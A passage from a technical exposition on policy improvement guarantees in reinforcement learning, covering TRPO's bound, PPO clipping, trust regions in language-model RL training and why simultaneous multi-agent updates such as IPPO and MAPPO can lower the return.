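This limits how far the return can fall but does not guarantee improvement, and the limit is weak. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the settings in the TRPO experiments, the permitted loss is 1,400 times $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the limit is informative only when $\epsilon_{\tilde\pi}$ is below about 0.07.

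### Discount factors near 1 and long episodes

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the main reason these bounds are loose. The coefficient $C$ is $360\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, $39{,}600\epsilon$ at 0.99 and $159{,}200\epsilon$ at 0.995. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, note that TRPO and its relatives work best with discount factors of 0.99 or 0.995, where the theoretical guarantees are weakest. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the lower bound on the change in average reward per step tends to minus infinity, although the true change stays finite.

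The cause is the assumption that a diversion may affect the agent for the whole remaining horizon. In many environments it does not, because the agent soon ends up where it would have been anyway. Dai and Gluzman therefore replace one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how slowly the effect of a disturbance fades from the sequence of states under the new policy. The kitchen robot tosses the same coin in both rooms, so its current room does not affect where it will be after the next step. The coefficient is then 1 for every discount factor, whereas the usual bound has a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. They also prove that no smaller coefficient would work in general for their way of bounding the change in visits. However, using the result requires knowing how quickly the effect of a disturbance fades under a policy that the agent has not yet tried.

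Large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, are an extreme case of a long horizon. The bound remains a standard starting point for training them. For example, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) begins its analysis from Theorem 1. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and there is usually one reward at the end and no discounting. For an output of $T$ tokens and a maximum KL divergence of $\delta$ per token, the classical argument limits the surrogate's error to $T(T-1)\delta$. For 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, Li and colleagues calculate a limit of 1,677 in a task where the reward is at most 1.

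They then tighten the argument. The coupling proof lets the probability of an earlier disagreement grow in proportion to the number of tokens. KL divergences also add up along the sequence, but Pinsker's inequality takes the square root of their sum, so the resulting shift grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. A further bound uses the divergence of the sequence as a whole, which is small when the two policies differ at only a few tokens. For the same output length and per-token divergence, and a whole-sequence divergence of 0.01, the best of these bounds is 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation distances are also smaller than Pinsker's inequality requires. This is at least 200 times smaller than the classical bound but still above the largest possible reward. The guarantees are therefore vacuous with these numbers, although Li and colleagues describe them as the first non-vacuous ones for long outputs.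 To lower the bound from 8.2 to 1, the product of the two KL divergences would have to be about 67 times smaller, and to guarantee improvement, the bound would have to fall further, below the predicted gain.

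## KL trust regions in practice

The penalty in Theorem 1 is too large to use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, the coefficient $C$ derived above is 39,600, so a predicted gain of 1 in the return offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of only 0.000025. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then move to probabilities of about 0.504 and 0.496. The published TRPO experiments allow a KL divergence of 0.01 per update, about 400 times as much, for which the theoretical penalty would be 396. This limit lets the same agent move to about 0.57 and 0.43.

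### From the theorem to TRPO

A smaller coefficient would allow longer steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that works reliably across problems. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the divergence. With $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network, the problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; L_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\theta_{\text{old}}, \theta) \le \delta$$

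This change alone breaks the minorise-maximise argument. For small $\delta$, the largest possible surrogate gain grows with $\sqrt{\delta}$ and the theoretical penalty grows with $\delta$, so the gain exceeds the penalty if the surrogate has a non-zero slope and $\delta$ is small enough. But the slope shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum, so no single $\delta$ is small enough for the whole of training. The penalised algorithm takes shorter steps as the slope shrinks, whereas the constrained one keeps taking steps of about the same size in KL.

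Enforcing a separate limit in every state is impractical, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. The policy may then change a lot in a rarely visited state, and Theorem 1, which uses the maximum divergence over all states, no longer gives a useful bound. Schulman and colleagues could limit the maximum on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. That version learned somewhat more slowly. They concluded that the two limits have a similar effect, but one easy task is weak evidence for this.

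The surrogate still contains exact advantages and a sum over all states and actions. TRPO estimates it from the old policy's experience, as the sample average of

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)}\; \hat Q(s,a)$$

The probability ratio corrects for sampling actions from the old policy. Using the action value $\hat Q$ instead of the advantage changes the expected objective only by a constant. In the "single path" variant, the agent runs whole episodes, and $\hat Q$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed the action. The "vine" variant resets a simulator to states along an episode and tries several actions from each, using the same random numbers for every action so that differences in outcome reflect the actions more than luck. Vine estimates are much less noisy, but they require far more simulation and a system that can return to any state.

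When values are estimated from samples, an improvement guarantee can hold at best with high probability. Schulman and colleagues write that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would carry over to their setting, but they leave it out, so TRPO has no stated guarantee that accounts for sampling error.

To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates it near the old weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate and $F$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence, known as the Fisher information matrix. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the old policy, so its leading term is quadratic. For a change $\Delta$ in the weights, the approximate problem and its solution are

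$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta \le \delta, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

The network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games has 33,500 weights, so $F$ has more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing $F$ because it solves $Fx = g$ step by step using only products of $F$ with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten steps were enough, and computing the products on 10% of the data made their total computation similar to that of one gradient.

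The approximations can be wrong away from the old weights, so the computed step may exceed the KL limit or even lower the surrogate. A line search corrects this by starting with the full step and shortening it until the sampled surrogate improves and the sampled average KL divergence is within $\delta$. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". But the search never measures the new policy's return, so it cannot detect when the surrogate is misleading.

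Suppose the kitchen robot, with its discount factor of 0.9, has only one parameter, the probability of picking the kitchen. This probability is now 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The quadratic approximation permits increasing it by 0.0707. That step has an actual KL divergence of 0.0101, slightly over the limit, so the line search rejects it. If the search then halves the step, the probability becomes 0.535 and the return rises from 5 to 5.35. The penalised algorithm, with $C = 180$ for this robot, would have raised the return to 5.14.

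### How far the return can fall

Apart from sampling error, the line search ensures that the surrogate gain is not negative and that the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues used the average-divergence bound to show that these two conditions limit how much performance an update can lose. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1,400 times the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state.

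Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.99. No return can exceed 100, and the coin-tossing policy earns 50. A step with a KL divergence of 0.01 has an expected advantage of 0.07 in either room, so the bound allows the return to fall by 99. Since the return cannot fall by more than 50, the bound gives no information. In fact, the step raises the return by 7.1. Even if we subtract this predicted gain from the possible loss, the average-divergence bound guarantees an improvement only when $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than 0.01.

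### TRPO's original experiments

Schulman and colleagues first tested two variants of TRPO on simulated robots that had to learn to swim, hop and walk. Both variants solved all the tasks. An earlier method, which used the same update direction but a tuned, fixed step-size parameter, never learned to hop or walk forward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games played from screen images. TRPO scored 20.9 in Pong, against 20.0 for deep Q-learning, the best-known method at the time, but its better variant scored 34 in Breakout, against 168 for deep Q-learning.

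The paper does not show that the return rose at every update. Its abstract says only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". The robot learning curves are averages over five runs, which can hide falls in individual runs, and the paper does not count the updates that lowered the return. Each Atari variant ran once per game, although performance varied substantially between runs.

### Why KL divergence

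The simplest way to limit an update is to limit how far the network's weights move, which gives the ordinary policy gradient. But the same change in weights can have very different effects on behaviour. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the robot's probability of picking the kitchen to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 changes this probability from 0.5 to 0.73, a KL divergence of 0.12. Raising it from 5 to 6 changes the probability from 0.993 to 0.998, a KL divergence of 0.0025. KL divergence depends only on the action probabilities, so expressing the same policy with different parameters does not change the trust region.

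In the quadratic approximation, this gives the direction $F^{-1}g$, the natural policy gradient that Kakade introduced in 2002. TRPO adds a rule for the length of each step.

Total variation distance also depends only on the action probabilities, and it gives a tighter bound. But it has a kink where the two policies coincide, like the absolute value function at zero, so it has no quadratic approximation there. Other smooth divergences would work as well as KL for short steps. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a family of them, including the chi-squared and Hellinger divergences, has the same quadratic approximation up to a constant factor, and extends Theorem 1 to them. The paper concludes that a sufficiently small trust region guarantees improvement, but, as with TRPO's constraint, how small it must be changes as the policy learns.

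KL divergence also adds up over independent choices, as in the earlier two-agent example, so several agents can divide one KL budget among themselves.

The two directions of KL divergence differ more as the steps get longer. TRPO measures from the old policy to the new one, while Achiam and colleagues measure from the new policy to the old one. The following table starts from the fair coin toss:

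| New probabilities | KL, old to new | KL, new to old | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.50 |

TRPO's direction of the KL divergence prevents the new policy from giving zero probability to an action that the old policy takes, which helps preserve exploration. The reverse direction allows the new policy to drop such actions but forbids any that the old policy never took. It also has a simple solution in a single state, where the best new policy multiplies each old probability by a factor proportional to $e^{A/\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ the weight of the KL penalty. For short steps, both directions give the same matrix $F$, so the choice barely affects TRPO's update.

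### PPO and the limits of clipping

TRPO's matrix products and line search are awkward for large networks. In 2017, Schulman and a different group of co-authors introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which uses only ordinary gradient steps. Let $r$ be the probability ratio of a sampled action, $A$ its estimated advantage and $w$ the clip width, often 0.2. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-w,\, 1+w)\, A\big)$$

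where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective rises with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that. For a negative advantage, it rises as the ratio falls to 0.8 and is flat below. The minimum leaves the gradient intact when a ratio has moved in the wrong direction. If the ratio of a good action has dropped to 0.5, for example, the gradient still pushes it back up.

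PPO takes many gradient steps on the same batch of experience. At the first step, all probability ratios between the new and old policies are 1, so clipping has no effect. At later steps, clipping only removes a sample's contribution to the gradient when that contribution would push its own ratio further outside the clipping range. PPO has no equivalent of TRPO's line search, which rejects a step that moves the policy too far.

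Wang, He and colleagues (2019) showed in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that clipping bounds neither the ratios nor the KL divergence. If clipping did keep the ratio of every action in a state between 0.8 and 1.2, it would enforce a trust region, because the KL divergence in that state could not exceed 0.0204, the value for the robot's change from 0.5 to 0.6.

The ratios leave the interval because all samples share the same network weights. Once a ratio is outside, gradients from other samples can push it further out. Wang and colleagues found the conditions for this in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. On simulated robots, the largest ratios exceeded 4, although the nominal limit was 1.2, and on three tasks more than 30% of the ratios ended outside the interval.

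The KL divergence between the old and new policies can be large even when the sampled probability ratios stay within PPO's clipping range, because PPO computes ratios only for the actions the agent took. Suppose that in some state the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first action. A new policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives a sampled ratio of 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite.

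Clipping still restrains the policy considerably. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping interval to 0.6 on either side or removed clipping, the ratios and divergences became much larger and learning failed on all their robot tasks. This partly contradicts an earlier study by Ilyas and colleagues, which attributed PPO's performance mainly to implementation details.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a corrected algorithm, Truly PPO, which adds a penalty once the KL divergence passes a limit. They proved that it improves monotonically, but the proof uses the maximum divergence over all states and the full coefficient $C$, which had been dropped from TRPO as too large. Their experiments used a coefficient of 5 and the divergence in sampled states, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The tighter control still helped in practice. On a simulated walking robot, Truly PPO reached a reward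 of 3,000 after 244,000 steps, while PPO took 454,000.

A fixed interval for the ratio also restricts unlikely actions most. With a clip width of 0.2, one update can raise an action's probability from 0.6 to 0.72, but only from 0.05 to 0.06. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, studied the consequences in a problem with a single state and three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and $-50$. The initial policy chose the second action 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. In their simplified model of PPO, the expected probability of the best action fell from 0.2 to about 0.001 within six updates. In a small test of ten runs from random starting policies, PPO got stuck on a worse action three times.

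Their remedy, TRGPPO, sets the interval for each action to the widest range of ratios that a KL limit permits, which gives unlikely actions more room. A limit of 0.02, for example, allows ratios up to about 1.2 for an action with probability 0.5 and up to about 4.4 for one with probability 0.01. But TRGPPO enforces the interval by clipping, so ratios can still move outside it, as they do in PPO.

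### Trust regions for language models

PPO's clipping became standard in training large language models. Many current systems use variants such as GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of learning a value function. At every token, the policy chooses among many thousands of actions, most of them very unlikely. Usually one program generates the text and another computes the gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The policy being trained therefore differs from the one that produced the data even before the first update.

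*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* explains why clipping works poorly in this setting. The average of $|r-1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy is exactly twice the total variation distance, so PPO in effect estimates that distance from a single sample. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it even though less than 1% of the probability has moved. PPO does not clip a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81, although 19% of the probability has moved.

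The paper's alternative, DPPO, blocks an update when the estimated divergence between the two distributions is too large and the update would push the sampled token's ratio further from 1. An estimate that takes little compute, the change in the sampled token's probability, worked about as well as one that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that such methods still have a weakness because they use the sampled ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy outward.

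The DPPO paper tested whether a trust region matters at the very low learning rates used for language models. A small model was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually get all of them right. The methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. DPPO also collapsed when it measured divergence from the training program's recomputed probabilities instead of the probabilities that had generated the text. No more than 0.5% of updates caused most of the damage. In these updates, the model lowered the probability of a token from a poor answer by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilised a method with no other trust region.

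This is good evidence that controlling the divergence prevents collapse, but it does not establish monotonic improvement. For long answers, the paper recommends a lower bound with a penalty of $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the total variation distances over all tokens, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. The surrogate gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, so this bound, like the linear penalties discussed earlier, cannot guarantee an improvement for any update.

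Other recent methods change what happens at the edge of the trust region. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a differentiable projection, which maps a policy outside the region back into it. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) uses a smooth penalty, so that a token outside the region receives a gradient back towards it instead of no gradient. Truly PPO uses a similar idea. The 2026 paper also states that TRPO's constrained optimisation guarantees monotonic improvement, but only the penalised algorithm with exact advantages has that guarantee.

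*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* widens the clipping interval for answers with larger advantages, following the exponential solution for the reverse KL divergence. If one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, its advantage is 0.875, and if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.125, so a rare correct answer gets a wider interval. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a small model trained this way answered 44.0% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 41.3% under a fixed interval.

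Cai and colleagues compared several divergences and ways of estimating them on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks. The best combination was KL divergence with each token's contribution weighted by its probability under the old policy, so that a large ratio on a very rare token counts for little. Compared with standard ratio clipping, it raised the average score by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding. These scores measure final performance, so they do not show whether each update improved the policy.

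Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt to recover a guarantee. They argue that blocking individual tokens cannot restore it, because this changes the gradient but not the divergence between the two policies. Their method, Trust Region Masking, discards an entire answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The guarantee still requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every context the model could reach, including those absent from the batch. If that holds, the method never discards anything. A low acceptance rate therefore proves that the condition fails, while a high rate only suggests that it holds. The method also discards long answers more often, because they contain more tokens that might exceed the threshold.

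In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model, discarding whole answers kept training stable, while PPO's clipping worsened the mismatch between the two programs. The threshold was 0.05 per token, which is 500 times a divergence of 0.0001. Even at 0.0001, Li and colleagues' best bound on the surrogate's error for 4,096 tokens was above the largest possible reward.

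## Why the guarantee fails when agents update at the same time

Theorem 1 also holds for a team if the whole team counts as one agent. The proof works whether an action is a single motor command or a list of ten, so the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ can replace $a$ and the joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi$ can replace $\pi$ at every step. The exact penalised algorithm, applied to the joint policy, therefore never lowers the team's return. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, write down the corresponding version of PPO, which clips the joint ratio:

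$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(R\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(R,\,1-w,\,1+w)\,A\big)\big], \qquad R = \prod_{i=1}^n r^i, \quad r^i = \frac{\tilde\pi^i(a^i \mid s)}{\pi^i(a^i \mid s)}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage of the joint action.

A joint policy is hard to use for agents that have to act separately. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, and the best joint policy may require coordination that separate agents cannot reproduce. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) add in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that simple attempts to distil a joint policy into separate ones often fail.

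The search can instead cover only products of individual policies. The guarantee still holds, because the old joint policy is such a product. But the agents' ratios multiply in the objective, so the best change for one agent depends on the changes the others make in the same update, and one program must compute all the changes together. This method also needs advantage estimates for joint actions, which Sun and colleagues expect to limit it to small teams. Joint ratios also vary widely in large teams, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

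### The objectives of IPPO and MAPPO

Two popular algorithms avoid joint ratios. In independent PPO, or IPPO, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested on SMAC, each agent runs PPO as if its teammates were part of the environment. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared it with multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO. Apart from a bonus for randomness in the policy, both algorithms maximise

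$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r^i A^i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r^i,\,1-w,\,1+w)\,A^i\big)\big], \qquad r^i = \frac{\tilde\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)}{\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)}$$

where $o^i$ is agent $i$'s local observation. They differ only in the value function behind the advantage estimate $A^i$. IPPO's value function sees the local observation, while MAPPO's also sees global information during training.

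In the original versions, all agents share one network. If each agent has its own network, the sum splits into $n$ separate problems, one per agent. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses this form of IPPO for a team of heterogeneous agents.

To compare this objective with the joint one, leave out the clipping and write each ratio as $r^i = 1 + d^i$, so that $d^i$ is zero when agent $i$ keeps its old policy. Suppose also that the advantages are exact. Since they average to zero under the old joint policy, the joint objective for two agents is

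$$\mathbb{E}[r^1 r^2 A] = \mathbb{E}[d^1 A] + \mathbb{E}[d^2 A] + \mathbb{E}[d^1 d^2 A]$$

IPPO and MAPPO keep the first two terms and drop the third, a product that measures how the two agents' policy changes affect each other. With ten agents, they drop 1,013 such products, 45 of them between pairs of agents. All these products are zero at the old policy, so the objectives with and without them have the same gradient there and differ only as the agents' policies change.

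Clipping each agent's ratio separately also differs from clipping the product of the ratios. With a clip width of 0.2, two ratios of 1.2 are both within the clipping range, but their product, 1.44, is outside it. Ratios of 1.5 and 0.7 are both outside the range, but their product, 1.05, is within it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the clipped objectives are lower bounds of different quantities, so Theorem 1 implies nothing about IPPO or MAPPO.

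### A game where two improvements make a loss

Kuba and colleagues show the failure in a game with a single state. Two agents each pick a real number, and both receive the reward

$$r(a^1, a^2) = a^1 a^2$$

Each agent draws its number from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and adjusts only the mean. Because the draws are independent, the expected reward is the product of the means, $\mu^1\mu^2$. The means start at $-0.25$ and $0.25$, so the initial expected reward is $-0.0625$.

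The KL divergence between two Gaussians with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. A limit of 0.5 therefore allows each agent to move its mean by up to 1.

Agent 1 calculates that the return is $0.25\mu^1$ when $\mu^2 = 0.25$, so it should raise its mean to 0.75. Agent 2 calculates that the return is $-0.25\mu^2$ when $\mu^1 = -0.25$, so it should lower its mean to $-0.75$. Either change alone would raise the return to 0.1875, but making both changes lowers it to $0.75 \times (-0.75) = -0.5625$.

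If agent 2 waits until agent 1 has updated, the return is $0.75\mu^2$, so agent 2 raises its mean $\mu^2$ to 1.25 instead. The return is then 0.9375.

| Update | New means | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $-0.25$ and $0.25$ | $-0.0625$ |
| Only agent 1 | $0.75$ and $0.25$ | $0.1875$ |
| Only agent 2 | $-0.25$ and $-0.75$ | $0.1875$ |
| Both at the same time | $0.75$ and $-0.75$ | $-0.5625$ |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | $0.75$ and $1.25$ | $0.9375$ |
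| Best joint step with the same total KL | $0.87$ and $1.12$ | $0.969$ |

Repeating the simultaneous update does not help. From 0.75 and $-0.75$, agent 1 lowers its mean and agent 2 raises its own, which takes them back to $-0.25$ and $0.25$. They alternate between these two points forever, although the return in this game has no upper limit.

The best joint step also has a mirror image, with means of $-1.12$ and $-0.87$ and the same return. If agent 1 aims for the positive solution and agent 2 for the negative one, the return is about $-0.75$. So even if both agents can solve the joint problem, they have to agree on which solution to use.

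Smaller simultaneous steps do work. If both agents move by $t$ in their preferred directions, the return changes by

$$(-0.25 + t)(0.25 - t) + 0.0625 = 0.5t - t^2$$

The change in return is positive for $t$ below 0.5 and largest at $t = 0.25$. Kuba and colleagues' statement that the reward falls in the joint update direction is therefore true only for steps longer than 0.5. TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01 allows a step of 0.14, which would raise the return by 0.05.

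How small the steps must be depends on where the agents start. From means of $-m$ and $m$, a step of $t$ changes the return by $2mt - t^2$, so the return rises only if the step is shorter than $2m$. At $m = 0.05$, the same step of 0.14 lowers the return. Because $2m$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed KL limit is safe for every starting point.

The guarantee can fail even when the agents keep the theorem's penalty instead of replacing it with a limit. Suppose two agents receive a reward of 1 only if they both go left or both go right. Agent 1 goes left with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.4, so they match 48% of the time. The discount factor is zero, which makes the penalty in the total variation form of Theorem 1 zero. Each agent then switches completely to its better action, which would raise the match rate to 60% if the other agent didn't change. But both change at once,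 so agent 1 always goes right, agent 2 always goes left, and they never match.

If the game were repeated with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalised agents would change their probabilities by only about 0.01, and the return would rise. The penalty is meant to cover changes in the state distribution, which cannot occur in a game with one state. Here it happens to be large enough to cover the agents' effect on each other.

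### The two sources of error

The performance difference identity holds for joint policies and makes it possible to separate these effects. Let $\bar A(s)$ be the expected advantage in state $s$ when all agents use their new policies, and $\bar A_i(s)$ the expected advantage when only agent $i$ does. Then

$$J(\tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}) - J(\boldsymbol\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_i \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)\,\bar A_i(s)}_{\text{predicted gains}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)\Big[\bar A(s) - \sum_i \bar A_i(s)\Big]}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \big[\rho_{\tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}}(s) - \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)\big]\bar A(s)}_{\text{state shift}}$$

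The state shift is the error from evaluating a new policy on the states that the old policy visited, and it also occurs with a single agent. The interaction is the sum of the products that IPPO and MAPPO leave out. In the game with reward $a^1a^2$, each agent predicts a gain of 0.25, the interaction is $-1$ and the state shift is zero, so the return changes by $0.25 + 0.25 - 1 = -0.5$.

The earlier example with "stop" and "go" shows the opposite case if one agent decides in $s_0$ whether to go and another decides in $s_1$ between good and bad. Only one agent's action matters in each state, so there is no interaction. The two agents together cause the error of $1.62b^2$, but all of it comes from the state shift.

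A single agent with exact advantages can rule out harm from the state shift by keeping its expected advantage at or above zero in every state, as classical policy iteration does. This does not protect agents that update at the same time, because every agent's individual expected advantage $\bar A_i(s)$ can be positive while the joint expected advantage $\bar A(s)$ is negative. In the game with reward $a^1a^2$, the two individual values are both 0.25 and the joint value is $-0.5$. Even classical policy iteration can therefore lower the return when agents update simultaneously.

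Both errors shrink with the square of the step. Suppose each of two agents changes its policy by a total variation distance of at most $\alpha$ in any state, and no joint action has an advantage larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The interaction is then at most

$$\frac{4\epsilon\alpha^2}{1-\gamma}$$

because each agent's changes in probability add up to at most $2\alpha$ in absolute value. The two policies together change by at most $2\alpha$, so Theorem 1 limits the state shift to

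$$\frac{16\gamma\epsilon\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Simultaneous updates can thus still improve the return if the steps are small enough, but an agent cannot determine how small from its own step alone. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) likewise argues that each agent must consider the others' updates when it sets its step size.

*Order Matters* (2023) and *B2MAPO* (2024) give what they call monotonic bounds for MAPPO, but they bound a different gap, the one between the true joint return and a surrogate that contains only one agent's ratio. This surrogate omits the predicted gains from the other agents' updates. In the game with reward $a^1a^2$, one agent's surrogate predicts a gain of $0.25t$, while the true change is $0.5t - t^2$. The difference is proportional to $t$ for small steps, so any bound on its size needs a linear term. Like the linear penalties discussed earlier,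 this term can exceed the predicted gain at every step size.

If only one agent changes its policy, the other agents' ratios are all 1, so the interaction disappears and the agent's own objective equals the joint objective. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication* (2022) uses this to argue that a TRPO update of one agent, with all the others fixed, improves the joint policy. Strictly, the guarantee holds for the exact penalised update but not for practical TRPO.

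### The environment as one agent sees it

Researchers often describe the same problem as non-stationarity, meaning that the environment's rules change while an agent is learning. If agent $i$'s teammates keep their policies fixed, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities are averages over the teammates' actions:

$$p(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} \boldsymbol\pi^{-i}(\mathbf{a}^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i})$$

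Here $-i$ stands for all agents except $i$. When these teammates update, the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces change, although the environment $P$ stays the same. The single-agent proof assumes that taking a given action in a given state has the same consequences before and after the update. According to Sun and colleagues, independent ratios violate this assumption.

They split the change in transitions into an endogenous part, which the agent's own update causes, and an exogenous part, which its teammates' updates cause. If every agent sees the full state, the split is

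$$\tilde p(s' \mid s) - p(s' \mid s) = \underbrace{\sum_{\mathbf a} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf a)\,\big[\tilde\pi^i - \pi^i\big]\,\boldsymbol\pi^{-i}}_{\text{endogenous}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\mathbf a} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf a)\,\tilde\pi^i\,\big[\tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}^{-i} - \boldsymbol\pi^{-i}\big]}_{\text{exogenous}}$$

where each policy stands for its probability of the relevant action in $s$.

Suppose a door opens only if two agents push at the same time, and each raises its probability of pushing from 0.5 to 0.6. The probability that the door opens then rises from 0.25 to 0.36. For agent 1, the endogenous part of this increase is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, which comes from its own update. The exogenous part is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, which comes from agent 2's update, because a push by agent 1 now opens the door 60% of the time instead of 50%. Theorem 1, applied to agent 1 alone, covers only the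 endogenous part.

The exogenous part is slightly larger because it includes the product of the two changes, $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Counting agent 2's update first would move this 0.01 to the endogenous part, so the exact split depends on the order.

In larger teams, most of the change comes from other agents' updates. If ten agents have to push together and each raises its probability of pushing from 0.90 to 0.91, the chance of opening rises by 0.041, and agent 1's update accounts for only 0.004 of that. Sun and colleagues apply the split repeatedly, changing one agent's policy at a time, until each part of the total change comes from one agent. This leads to their theorem for independent ratios, which limits the combined change of all agents.

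Sun and colleagues state the split for agents that each see only a local state. The transition probabilities then also depend on how likely the teammates' states are, given what the agent sees. Those likelihoods change with the policies too, but the proof's formula omits them.

Rewards can also be non-stationary. The game with reward $a^1a^2$ has no transitions, but agent 1's expected reward per unit of its mean action changes from 0.25 to $-0.75$ when agent 2 updates its policy.

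MAPPO's central value function does not solve this problem. It gives the agents better estimates of the old joint policy's values, but the agents in Kuba and colleagues' game fail even with exact values. Experimental results are mixed on whether it helps in other ways. On the SMAC map "corridor", Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report win rates of 80% for IPPO and 0% for MAPPO, taking the MAPPO figure from another group's work. Yu and colleagues report 98% for IPPO and 100% for MAPPO, so differences in implementation probably explain the earlier gap. They found a clear advantage for MAPPO in five-player Hanabi, a card game, where it averaged 23.0 points and IPPO averaged 20.8.

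The groups that tested IPPO and MAPPO both suspect that PPO works well for teams because it keeps each agent's policy from changing much in one update. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from IPPO, it performed poorly on all six SMAC maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate did not fix this. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did worse on SMAC with 15 passes over each batch of data than with 5 or 10, whereas tens of passes are common for a single agent in continuous control. They also found that clip widths of at least 0.2 often led to worse policies, while a width of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently good final results.

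These findings fit the theory, since shorter steps reduce the interaction between agents. But shorter steps also reduce the state shift and limit the damage from poor advantage estimates, and neither group measured these effects separately.

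## Homogeneous agents and shared parameters

Kuba and colleagues write that IPPO and MAPPO, whose original versions share one network among all agents, are designed for homogeneous agents, by which they mean agents with the same action space and the same policy parameters. Other researchers call a game homogeneous if exchanging the agents makes no difference to it. The word therefore covers three properties, which have different effects on an improvement guarantee:

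| Property | What it contributes | Does a guarantee need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical action spaces | One network can serve as every agent's policy | No |
| Shared parameters | One set of weights determines the whole joint policy | No, and sequential updates need separate parameters |
| Game symmetric under relabelling | The best shared policy may be as good as the best separate policies | No, because it concerns the best achievable return and not the updates |

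Theorem 1, applied to the joint policy, requires none of these properties. Simultaneous updates can lower the return even when the agents have identical action spaces, as happens in the game with reward $a^1a^2$.

### One network with joint ratios

If all agents use the same weights $\theta$, the joint policy is

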